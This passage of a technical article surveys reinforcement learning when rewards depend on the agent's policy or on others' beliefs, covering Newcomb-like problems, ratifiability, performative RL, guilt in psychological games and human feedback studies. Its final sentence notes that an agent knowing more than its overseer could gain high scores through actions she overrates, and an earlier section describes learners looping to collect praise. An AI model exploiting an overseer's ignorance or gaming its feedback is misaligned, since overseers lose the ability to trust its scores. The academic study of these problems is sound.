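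Bell and colleagues use smaller amounts. If you one-box with probability p, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p, and the transparent box always contains 5. One-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5, so the policy's value is

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to one-box every time. Fixed rewards of 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing would leave every policy's value unchanged, so a Markov reward represents the ranking. But the agent does not receive these rewards.

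| Probability of staying, or of one-boxing | Staying earns | Fleeing earns | Policy's value | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | Policy's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| ½ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing in every row, so an agent that compares the average rewards of the two actions will learn to two-box and end up with 5 instead of 10. The careful car can face the same problem. Letting another driver in is always the better action at that moment, but when other drivers know the car is willing to do it, the roads become worse for the car whatever it does.

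If the predictor foresaw the action itself perfectly, the agent would receive 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, and the problem would be an ordinary MDP. Bell and colleagues think a predictor who knows only the policy is more realistic for AI. A program can choose pseudo-randomly, and someone who has read its code may know the probabilities without knowing the result.

Representing a ranking of policies is therefore different from learning a good policy from the rewards received. In Newcomb's problem, a fixed reward for each action can represent the ranking, but the rewards the agent receives lead it away from the best policy. Death in Damascus has no fixed rewards for actions that represent the ranking, but the received rewards lead the agent towards the best policy, because an agent that stays more than half the time gets more reward by fleeing, and vice versa.

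In both problems, the goal can still be expressed as an expected sum of rewards, because the reward for each outcome is fixed. Survival is worth 10 under every policy, and so is the money in a full box. The axioms behind the Markov Reward Theorem concern lotteries over histories, however those lotteries come about. If the history records whether you survived, a reward of 10 for surviving ranks all policies correctly. But in both problems, you can't give each action a value that doesn't depend on the policy.

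### Ratifiable policies

When others respond to an agent's policy, the policy is ratifiable if every action it chooses has the highest expected return available, given that the agent is following that policy. The idea comes from ratificationism, a school of decision theory that distinguishes a decision from the act it leads to. On this view, a decision is rational only if the act still looks best once the decision has been made. In an NDP, the policy is the decision and the action is the act.

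In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time. One-boxing every time isn't ratifiable because, when the predictor expects one-boxing, two-boxing would earn 15 instead of 10. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, which is also the best policy.

The main theorem of Bell and colleagues is about value-based learners such as Q-learning, which estimate the value of each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner's policy settles down and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy must be ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. If the learner regularly chose a worse action in such a state, its accurate estimates would be higher for a better action, and it would change its policy. When the policy settles down, Q-learning's estimates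 become accurate if small changes in policy have small effects, the learner keeps trying every action, and it uses suitable learning rates.

A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that the actions it still takes are equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, so a learner could settle on one-boxing if it stopped trying two-boxing early enough.

A ratifiable policy exists whenever small changes in policy have small effects, but it can be very bad. Bell and colleagues describe a problem with two actions in which the first always earns 1 more than the second, but both rewards fall by 100(p − ½)², where p is the probability of the first action. The best policy has p = 0.505 and a value of about 0.5. The first action is better under every policy, so the only ratifiable policy is to always choose it, which has a value of 1 − 25 = −24.

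There can also be several ratifiable policies. Suppose an agent plays a coordination game against a copy that uses the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 if they differ. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both ratifiable, since an agent that switched alone would get 0. Choosing A a third of the time is also ratifiable, because both actions then get 2/3 on average. The values of these policies are 2, 1 and 2/3, and the theorem doesn't determine which one a learner will reach.

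Philosophers disagree about whether a rational decision has to be ratifiable. The theorem holds either way, because it describes what these algorithms do, not what they should do.

### Learners that never settle

The theorem limits where a learner's policy can settle, but the policy may not settle at all. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, except that with a small probability ε it tries something else. As ε shrinks, it can't settle on the even mixture in Death in Damascus, because it always strongly favours one city. It may visit each city half the time over many years, but Death responds to each day's policy, not to the long-run frequencies. With ε = 0.01, the value of its policy on any day is about 0.2, compared with 5 for the even mixture.

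A softmax learner can mix actions more evenly. It chooses actions with higher estimates more often, and a "temperature" controls how strongly it favours them. As the temperature falls towards zero, even small differences between the estimates determine its choice. Bell and colleagues built the Repellor Problem to show that this kind of learner can also fail to settle. The problem has three actions, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose each a third of the time. But close to this policy, the most likely action has the highest expected reward. If the probabilities are 35%, 33% and 32%, the expected rewards are about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92. The learner therefore chooses the first action even more often, which moves it away from the only policy on which it could settle. Bell and colleagues prove that, on this problem, a softmax learner that keeps exploring while its temperature falls to zero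 almost surely never converges.

Other problems are easier. In an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, going to Aleppo when Death is there earns 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which earns about 6.7 on average. Bell and colleagues simulated learners whose temperature after n rounds was n raised to the power −α, so a larger α meant faster cooling. For each value of α, they ran at least 20,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds. They counted a run as successful if the learner ended up valuing Aleppo at 5.5 or more, since a learner stuck on Aleppo would value it at about 5. Learners that cooled slowly enough reliably found the right mixture.

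The results were different for loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The opponent chooses each option with the same probability as the agent, so an agent that plays the same option every time always draws. The three policies that do this are the best ones, with a value of 0. None of them is ratifiable because, for example, paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each option a third of the time, which has a value of (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3.

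In five runs with a softmax learner and five with an ε-greedy learner, the choices kept oscillating, though more and more slowly for the ε-greedy learners. Bell and colleagues suspect that neither kind of learner ever converges in this game, but they haven't proved it.

A learner can sometimes do better by failing to converge. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01 plays one option 99% of the time, so it draws nearly every round and loses only about 0.09 per round on average. It would lose 3 per round if it converged to the ratifiable policy. In Death in Damascus, a learner does better if it converges, so convergence is a poor guide to how well a learner does.

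### Committing in advance

Economists study a related situation called a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower chooses the best response. Suppose a car company is the leader, and a driver who cuts in front of one of its cars gains 1 if the car yields and loses 9 if it doesn't. If the car yields with probability y, the driver's average gain from cutting in is y − 9(1 − y) = 10y − 9, so a rational driver cuts in only when y is above 0.9. Such drivers would constantly cut in front of cars that always yield, but never in front of cars that yield 85% of the time, so those cars would never need to yield.

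The driver's response changes abruptly at 0.9, which violates the assumption that small changes in policy have small effects. Real drivers probably respond less sharply. Bell and colleagues note that most people don't reason rationally about small chances of large losses, such as car crashes, and have only a rough idea of how a car behaves. An NDP can include any response, whereas a Stackelberg follower maximises a utility function. However, game theory can provide recommendations for several players at once.

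Ratifiability connects the two approaches. If an agent plays a symmetric game against someone with the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when both players using it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing policy alone. A leader often does better by committing to a non-equilibrium policy, but the best commitment can be hard to find. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) cites a proof that computing it is NP-hard in games with several states.

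### Retraining after the world has changed

Mandal and colleagues study environments in which deploying a policy π produces an MDP, M(π), with its own transitions and rewards. As with NDPs, the modeler doesn't have to specify what the other people want. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) describes this as an advantage over Stackelberg models.

A policy is performatively optimal if it has the highest value when each policy is evaluated in the MDP it produces. It is performatively stable if it is optimal in the MDP it produces, with that MDP held fixed. A policy that is ratifiable in every state is performatively stable, because a policy is optimal in a fixed MDP if no change of action in any state improves on it.

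An example from Mandal and colleagues has one state and two actions, *a* and *b*. If the agent chooses *a* with probability θ, then *a* earns ½ − εθ and *b* earns ½ + εθ, for a small positive ε. Since *b* is better whenever θ is above 0, the stable policy is always to choose *b*, which earns ½ per step. But choosing *a* some of the time raises the reward for *b*, so the best policy has θ = ¼ and earns ½ + ε/8 per step.

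Companies often retrain a system on recent data, deploy it and retrain again when the data change. This is a natural way to look for a stable policy, but it may not find one. In Death in Damascus, retraining on data from a policy of staying gives a policy of fleeing, and retraining on data from the fleeing policy gives a policy of staying again.

Mandal and colleagues make retraining converge by subtracting a penalty from the objective that discourages extreme policies. In Death in Damascus, the penalty could be (λ/2)(p² + (1 − p)²). If the last policy stayed with probability p, the next one stays with probability

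½ − (10/λ)(p − ½).

With λ = 20, each round of retraining halves the policy's distance from an even mixture and moves it to the other side, so the probability of staying goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.6, 0.45 and so on. With λ below 10, the swings grow. The general theorem guarantees convergence when λ is large enough compared with how strongly the environment responds to the policy, but the required λ can be enormous. With two states, γ = 0.9, transitions that never change and a reward sensitivity of 0.01, the theorem requires λ above about 6,800. Rewards between 0 and 1 would then hardly affect the policy, although retraining may also converge with a much smaller λ.

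In Newcomb's problem, retraining converges without any penalty, but it converges to two-boxing. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the optimal policy instead. Their algorithm deploys slightly different policies and compares the results to estimate how changes to the policy affect its value. In Newcomb's problem, raising the probability of one-boxing lowers the value at a rate of 5, because one-boxing earns less than two-boxing when the boxes' contents are fixed, and raises it at a rate of 10, because the opaque box is full more often. A value-based learner accounts only for the first effect, while Chen and Huang's method measures the net rate of +5 and moves towards one-boxing.

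One algorithm provably approaches an optimal policy in polynomial time, but under strict conditions. The environment must respond smoothly to changes in the policy, every policy must visit every state often enough, and the objective must include a sufficiently large bonus for randomness. That policy is optimal for the objective with the bonus, which may differ from the original goal.

In practice, other drivers take time to notice how a car behaves. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) models this delay by letting the environment depend on its previous condition as well as on the deployed policy. If a company chooses a new policy every month and the state includes what drivers currently expect, the problem of choosing each month's policy is again an MDP.

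### Mixtures of policies

If the environment's response can change abruptly, there may be no single stable policy. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, therefore considers mixtures of policies, in which the agent draws a policy at random for each episode and the environment responds to the one drawn. Farina and Perdomo had earlier studied predictions that affect what they predict, and shown that some mixture is always stable, however abrupt the response. Mandal shows that a stable mixture may not exist when the policy also affects the transitions.

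In a simplified version of his example, a robot must pass two checkpoints, going left or right at each. A saboteur who knows the robot's policy blocks the same side at both checkpoints, whichever side makes the robot more likely to fail. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose between two policies, one that goes left slightly more than half the time and one that goes right slightly more than half the time. The saboteur then blocks each side half the time, and the robot gets through about a quarter of the time.

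Given the sides the saboteur has been blocking, changing what the robot does at only one checkpoint doesn't help. If it always goes left at the first and tosses a coin at the second, it still gets through a quarter of the time. But if it goes left at both, it gets through whenever the right is blocked, which is half the time. So the mixture is locally stable but not globally stable, and Mandal proves that no mixture in his example is globally stable.

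The comparison holds the saboteur's choices fixed, just as ordinary regret holds the opponent's recorded moves fixed. If the robot actually went left at both checkpoints, the saboteur would block the left and the robot would never get through. A quarter is the best any policy can achieve against this saboteur, so the lack of a globally stable mixture doesn't mean the robot is doing badly.

Mandal's algorithm finds a nearly locally stable mixture without assuming anything about how the environment responds, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T deployments. For global stability, he has to assume that the policy can change the transition probabilities by only a limited amount, and his guarantee still leaves an error that grows with this amount.

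### Environments that simulate the agent

In some environments, the reward depends on what the agent would do in a situation that hasn't arisen. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. In a room with a button, the agent gets a reward of 1 for pressing it and −1 for not doing so. In a room without one, a simulation determines whether the agent would have pressed a button. The agent gets −1 if it would have and 1 if it wouldn't.

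Always pressing the button earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per room, and never pressing it earns +0.5. Never pressing is the better policy, but it isn't ratifiable, because when a button is present, pressing it earns 2 more than not pressing it and doesn't reduce later rewards. After 100,000 steps, four standard learning algorithms had average rewards between −0.50 and −0.24.

These environments are more general than NDPs. *Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) explains that an NDP depends on the agent's current policy, while a simulation can also show how the agent would act after training that it never received. Two agents that behave identically in every situation they can reach may therefore earn different rewards. In the earlier example, no reward could express an owner's demand about a level crossing that the robot never visits. An environment that simulates the robot at the crossing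 could reward it for meeting that demand.

Alexander and colleagues propose a modification called a "reality check". If the agent finds an action in its history that it would not have taken, it repeats a single action from then on. This never happens in reality, but it makes the agent's behaviour in impossible simulated histories very simple, and so makes the rewards easier to predict. The modification clearly improved the results of two standard algorithms in two test environments, each of which combined balancing a pole on a cart with rewards based on simulations. It doesn't help with the button, because a simulation that only adds a button to the current room contains no action that the agent wouldn't have taken.

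Alexander and Pedersen describe state augmentation for a similar problem. A guard in a computer game can see the player but gets a penalty for acting differently than he would if the player were invisible. Their method adds to each observation the action the guard would take if he couldn't see the player. The penalty then depends only on the observation and the action, and the guard can learn when protecting a treasure is worth the penalty. The missing information here is about the guard's own policy, and the guard can calculate it.

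### Choosing whole policies

A more general fix is to treat each policy as a single action. In Death in Damascus, the options would include "always stay", "always flee" and "toss a coin", with values of 0, 0 and 5. In Newcomb's problem, "always one-box" would have a value of 10 and "always two-box" a value of 5. The rewards are then fixed, so this is an ordinary problem with a deterministic solution, which is to pick the policy with the highest value. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a learner that assigns values directly to policies converges to the best policy it considers.

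The number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of states. With ten states and two actions in each, a value-based learner needs 20 estimates, but there are 1,024 deterministic policies. If the agent can also randomise in steps of 10 percentage points, it has 11 choices in each state and about 26 billion policies. It must also follow each policy for long enough that others notice and respond. A learner can reduce this work by using what it knows about one policy to predict the value of similar ones. Bell and colleagues mention neural networks that do this, but say it remains to be seen whether they are practical.

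If a whole policy counts as one step, a reward can represent any ranking of a finite set of policies by giving higher numbers to the better ones. The claim that goals are sums of stepwise rewards then becomes nearly trivial, as it does when the state includes the entire history.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested agents that choose among whole policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decisions for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also have a set of hypotheses without probabilities, and it judges each policy by its expected value under the worst of them. The theory assigns value to whole histories, so it doesn't require a reward at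 each step.

If you judge policies by their worst case, you drop the assumption that uncertain returns are valued at their average. Suppose you know nothing about where Death is, not even whether he has read your policy. Staying and fleeing each have a worst case of 0, but tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected value of 5 wherever Death is. The mixture is better than both of its components, which violates the independence axiom.

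Aryal and colleagues' agent has a list of candidate policies, including randomised ones. At each step, it calculates the worst-case expected value of every candidate, chooses the best and draws an action from it. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 1, and the opaque box contains 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. If the predictor has accuracy α and the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The policy's value is therefore

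10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p),

which increases with p when α is above 0.55 and decreases when α is below it. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy for each accuracy, one-boxing above 0.55 and two-boxing below it.

The agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. It also had only one hypothesis, so its worst-case expected value was the same as its ordinary expected value. Any agent that picked the policy with the highest expected value would have made the same choices. The experiment therefore supports choosing among whole policies but doesn't show that worst-case reasoning is necessary.

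Worst-case reasoning did matter in Aryal and colleagues' other experiments, where nobody responds to the policy. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. Each arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 can change at every step, within 0.3–0.7 for the first arm and 0.4–0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It can fall short of the better arm by at most 0.3 per step, while an agent that always chooses the first arm can fall short by 0.5. But the Bayesian agents in the comparison were certain of one pair of chances, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

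In the last experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the first arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability of either 1% or 99%. The table shows the results for Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

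| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 steps, in which always choosing the worse arm in a safe world would give a regret of 40. So the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm almost every time to avoid a trap that usually wasn't there.

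## Can reward depend on what others believe or expect?

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's belief matters because it determines how much money is in the opaque box. People also care about beliefs that change no material outcome. Leaving a waiter no tip feels worse if he was counting on one, even though he gets nothing either way.

Economists call an interaction a psychological game if a player's payoff depends on beliefs as well as on what happens. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) traces the idea to a 1989 paper by John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti. In 2009, Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg extended the theory to players who revise their beliefs during the game and whose payoffs depend on the revised beliefs. Their version also covers players who are unsure of each other's preferences or whose expectations turn out to be wrong.

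### Guilt over a small gift

Suppose Ann has 10 coins and gives x of them to Bob, who expects e. Each coin she keeps is worth 1 to her, and she loses 2 for each coin by which her gift falls short of his expectation. Her payoff is

10 − x − 2 × max(e − x, 0).

Giving nothing is worth 10 to Ann if Bob expected nothing, but only 2 if he expected 4 coins. Ann ends up with 10 coins and Bob with none in both cases, so no utility function over both people's coins can give both values. Ann does best to give exactly what Bob expects, because each coin up to that point costs her 1 and reduces her guilt by 2.

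If Bob forms his expectation before Ann chooses, and she knows what it is, adding it to the state makes the reward Markov.

| State | Reward for giving 0 | Reward for giving 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob expects 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Bob expects 4 | 2 | 6 |

This is ordinary state augmentation, except that the missing fact is what Bob expects. If Ann can't tell, she has to average over the possibilities. Suppose he is equally likely to expect 0 or 4 coins. Every gift from 0 to 4 coins is then worth 6 to her, whereas a gift of 2 would be worth 8 if she knew he expected 2. Her state therefore has to include the probabilities of his possible expectations, not just their average.

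Bob may also learn from past gifts. Suppose Ann gets 10 new coins every day, and Bob's expectation moves halfway towards her latest gift. This is still an MDP, with his current expectation as the state. If he starts by expecting 4, giving 4 every day earns Ann 6 a day. Giving nothing earns her 2, then 6, 8, 9 and so on, as his expectation falls. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 60 for always giving 4 and about 85 for never giving anything. Ann should match Bob's expectation if γ is below 2/3, but give him nothing if γ is above it. A patient person who hates guilt should therefore disappoint Bob until he stops expecting anything. This seems inconsiderate, but it follows because the reward includes a penalty for disappointing Bob and no benefit for what he receives.

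### When the expectation follows the policy

Now suppose there is only one gift, and Bob knows Ann's policy. She gives 4 coins with probability p and otherwise nothing, so he expects 4p coins on average.

| Probability of giving 4 | Bob expects | Giving 4 earns | Giving 0 earns | Policy's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| ½ | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| ¾ | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

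The payoff for giving nothing now depends on p, the probability that Ann gives something. Her policy's value is 10 − 12p + 8p². Because this is a curve, no fixed rewards for the two gifts can rank all her policies correctly. As in other policy-dependent environments, a learner may also settle on a poor policy. Always giving 4 is ratifiable, because giving nothing would earn only 2 while Bob expects 4. Never giving anything is also ratifiable, and it earns Ann 4 more.

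As in Death in Damascus, the goal is still an expected sum of rewards if the history includes the relevant fact, here Bob's expectation. But unlike the traveller's survival, which anyone can see, Bob's expectation can't be inferred from the coins, so an observer who records only the coins can't compute Ann's reward.

### Do people keep promises out of guilt?

Charness and Dufwenberg tested whether people act on guilt of this kind. In their game, player A chooses whether to go in or stay out. If A stays out, both players get $5. If A goes in, player B can either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. If B rolls, B gets $10, and A gets $12 unless the die shows a 1, in which case A gets nothing. An A who gets nothing can't tell whether B kept the $14 or rolled a 1.

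Rolling gives A an average of $10, so if B believes that A puts the probability of rolling at τ, B believes that A expects 10τ dollars. If g is B's sensitivity to guilt, not rolling is worth 14 − 10gτ to B. This is less than the 10 B gets from rolling when gτ is above 0.4, so B should then roll. With g = ½, that requires a τ above 0.8, and with g = 1, a τ above 0.4.

The payoff depends on B's belief about A's belief, so B can evaluate it without knowing what A expects. But learning is harder than in an ordinary repeated game, where players can learn from each other's past choices. Here they may also have to learn what others believe, which choices reveal only indirectly.

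In some sessions, B could first send A a written message. The share of B's who rolled was 44% without messages and 67% with them. When staying out paid $7 instead of $5, the shares were 25% and 49%. Messages from A to B made no significant difference.

Preferences about how to divide money can't explain the effect of B's messages, since B's choices lead to the same payments with or without a message. Some theories in which people return kindness predict the opposite effect. If A expects B to roll, A's decision to go in looks less like a favour, so B has less reason to return it.

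The guilt explanation fits better. After everyone had chosen, the A's guessed how many B's had rolled, and the B's guessed the average guess of the A's who had gone in. In the $5 sessions where B could send messages, B's who rolled guessed 73% on average, and those who didn't roll guessed 45%. The difference was significant in all five versions of the experiment.

But the beliefs may not have caused the behaviour. People who intend to roll may assume that others can predict it. People may also dislike breaking a promise, whatever anyone expects. Of the 48 B's who promised to roll, 79% did so, compared with 33% of the 43 who could have promised but didn't.

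These explanations require different states. If B dislikes breaking promises, a Markov reward needs only one bit in the state to record whether B promised, but if B dislikes disappointing A, the state must include B's belief about what A expects.

Charness and Dufwenberg argue for guilt partly because B's with similar guesses were no more likely to roll when they could send a message than when A could send one. However, B's who promised guessed 63% on average, compared with 55% for the others. This 8-point gap is small compared with the 46-point gap in how often they rolled. The guesses may understate the effect of a promise, since each B estimated the average belief of many A's rather than the belief of the A who had read the promise.

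*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separated promises from expectations by switching partners. Students exchanged messages in pairs, and a computer then randomly chose one student in each pair to decide whether to roll, with the same payoffs in euros. In half of the pairs, the computer then gave the decider a new recipient. Deciders knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier conversation, but recipients didn't know whether they had been switched. A recipient who had received a promise should therefore have expected the same treatment either way.

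The table shows results for deciders who had promised to roll. The belief is the decider's estimate of how confident the recipient was, from 0 to 1.

| Recipient | Average belief | Deciders who rolled |
|---|---|---|
| The person they had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| A new person who had a promise from someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
| A new person who had no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

Deciders were much more likely to roll for someone they had made a promise to than for someone who had received a promise from another person, although their beliefs in the two cases did not differ significantly. Deciders treated new recipients almost the same whether or not those recipients had been promised anything, although those with a promise seemed to expect more. Vanberg concludes that people care about keeping their word for its own sake.

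This is good evidence that expectations don't explain the whole effect of a promise, but it doesn't rule out guilt. Only 56 decisions involved new recipients without a promise, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect of expectations. Later experiments have found causal evidence that expectations matter, so a realistic state may need to include both the promise and the belief.

### Praise that depends on the learner's habits

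When a person supplies an agent's rewards, their beliefs about the agent can affect the rewards they give. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. Participants rated each step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

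In the first two episodes, each dog walked straight through the forbidden cells ("bad"), avoided them by a long route ("alright") or took the shortest permitted route ("good"). In the third episode, every dog took the long route. Its first step received an average rating of 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. People tended to reward the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and punish it otherwise.

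No reward based only on the dog's position and move can produce these ratings, so the experiment shows that human feedback isn't Markov in the dog's position. A reward that also depends on the first two episodes could produce them, because participants judged the dog by what they had seen. The experiment therefore doesn't show that feedback depends on the policy beyond what past behaviour reveals.

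MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage function, which is the value of an action minus the average value of the actions the learner currently takes. Suppose three actions have values of 0, 6 and 10, and the choice doesn't affect later steps.

| Learner's current habit | Feedback for the worst action | Feedback for the middle action | Feedback for the best action |
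|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Always the middle | −6 | 0 | 4 |
| Always the best | −10 | −4 | 0 |

A trainer praises the middle action if the learner has been doing badly and criticizes it if the learner has been doing well. The trainer also praises the best action less as the learner adopts it, so the trainer can eventually stop watching.

This feedback is useless as a reward to be summed. The advantages of a learner's actions, weighted by how often it takes them, always average zero. If the trainer knew the policy exactly, every policy would have an expected total of zero, so maximising the total would not favour any policy over another.

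The learner can instead use each piece of feedback to adjust its policy. MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH algorithm makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, by an amount that depends on the size of the feedback. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, these adjustments lead to a policy that small changes can't improve. The trainer's goal can still be an ordinary discounted return, which the learner uses the feedback to increase.

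One test compared COACH with TAMER, an earlier algorithm that treats each rating as an example of a fixed reward function. A trainer taught a small robot to stay still when it saw a ball and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. With TAMER, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, then taught it to approach the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it one small reward for this, it moved forward. The small reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still, whereas under COACH any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to do it.

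COACH also learned five robot behaviours in less than two minutes each. But the only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used the kind of feedback that COACH is designed for, so these tests don't show how well it works with ordinary users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to agents that learn from raw images in the game Minecraft.

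### Reward as a message

A teacher can also use praise to tell the learner which actions are correct. Suppose a dog must take four steps along a path to reach a house, and its owner gives it a biscuit worth 1 for each step forward and nothing for a step back. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, walking straight to the house has a return of about 3.4. Stepping forward and back forever has a return of about 5.3, so a dog that maximises its return never reaches the house. Potential-based shaping would prevent this by giving the dog a negative reward for each step back.

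A dog that understands biscuits as messages doesn't have this problem. Suppose it initially thinks a step is 50% likely to be correct, and believes that its owner rewards correct steps 90% of the time and incorrect ones 10% of the time. One biscuit raises the probability that the step is correct to 90%, and a second raises it to about 99%. The dog learns almost nothing from further biscuits, whereas for a reward-maximiser each biscuit is worth as much as the last, apart from discounting.

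*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used this difference to study how people teach. Participants rated isolated moves by virtual dogs on a small grid, where the dogs had to follow a path to a house and avoid a garden. Of 39 participants, 36 gave ratings that made a loop of moves rewarding overall, even by their own judgement of which combinations of rewards and punishments a dog would like. One six-step loop through the garden had an average total reward of 1.2, on a scale where a few treats were worth 1 and a shock −1.

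Two patterns were common. About 15 participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as we would expect if feedback were a message about each action. Another 16 rewarded any move onto the path, including moves in the wrong direction. The second pattern doesn't clearly fit either theory, although Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it to go home.

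In another experiment, the dog improved over time whatever the participants did. If feedback matched the advantage function, praise for correct steps would disappear once the dog had mastered the task. Praise did decline, but after seven perfect days the average rating for the intermediate steps was still about 0.4. The total for the six-step loop was no longer clearly above zero, though shorter loops may still have had positive totals.

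The most direct test used dogs that actually learned from the feedback. Some maximised reward, while others inferred which behaviour the teacher wanted. Participants could teach both kinds to stay on the path, but generally only the second kind learned to enter the house. The reward-maximisers went back and forth collecting praise, and participants did not respond by reducing the rewards for intermediate steps. Simulated teachers succeeded with every kind of learner by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing mistakes, so reward-maximisers could learn the task.

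The results were similar when the virtual learner was a child. They don't show that real dogs or children would exploit the loops, since walking takes effort and a learner may want to reach the house anyway. But people also seem to interpret the feedback they receive as communication. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to be as effective as a harmful one if it sends a message.

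Abel and Ho propose that rewards are a notation for preferences over policies. If so, a teacher's praise can convey a goal, but the learner has to interpret the praise by some rule other than adding it up.

### An overseer who pays for expected results

A trainer may also have to judge an action before its results are visible. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that chooses whatever action will get the highest score from an overseer. The overseer sets the score equal to the utility she expects the outcome to have, given what she knows and sees.

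The agent's score depends on how she reasons about the action. Evidential decision theory values an action by what one should expect after learning that she took it. Causal decision theory values an action by what it would cause, and treats anything the action can't affect, such as the contents of a box, as independent of the choice.

Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with the original amounts, $1,000 and $1,000,000, and a predictor who is right 90% of the time. The overseer sees only which boxes the agent takes, because the money goes into an investment that she can't observe. If a causal overseer thinks beforehand that the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, the scores are as follows.

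| Agent's action | Evidential overseer's score | Causal overseer's score |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 900,000 | 500,000 |
| Two-boxing | 101,000 | 501,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes if its overseer uses evidential decision theory and two-boxes if its overseer uses causal decision theory, whichever theory the agent itself uses. The overseer's beliefs fix a score for each action, so the agent chooses the higher-scoring action under either theory.

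If the overseer counts the money before setting the score, her theory no longer matters because the score is the amount received. The agent still has to decide how its choice relates to what is in the box, so a causal agent two-boxes and an evidential agent one-boxes.

A causal overseer who sees only the action agrees that two-boxing usually means the opaque box is empty, so her honest estimate of the payoff after seeing the agent take both boxes is $101,000. If she bases rewards on these estimates, the agent will one-box, which she considers irrational. To make it two-box, she has to give a reward of 501,000 for an action that she expects to have yielded much less.

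If the overseer waits to see the results before assigning the reward, the reward is more accurate and the agent may learn faster, but the choice of decision theory is left to the agent. Oesterheld therefore advises that if designers want the overseer to make that choice, she should assign the reward before she observes anything new about the world. If she uses both the action and its visible results, the designers need to make sure that she and the agent follow the same decision theory.

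His model covers a single decision by an agent that already understands its situation, and it assumes the overseer knows everything the agent knows. If the agent knew more than the overseer, it could get a high score by choosing actions that she overrates.

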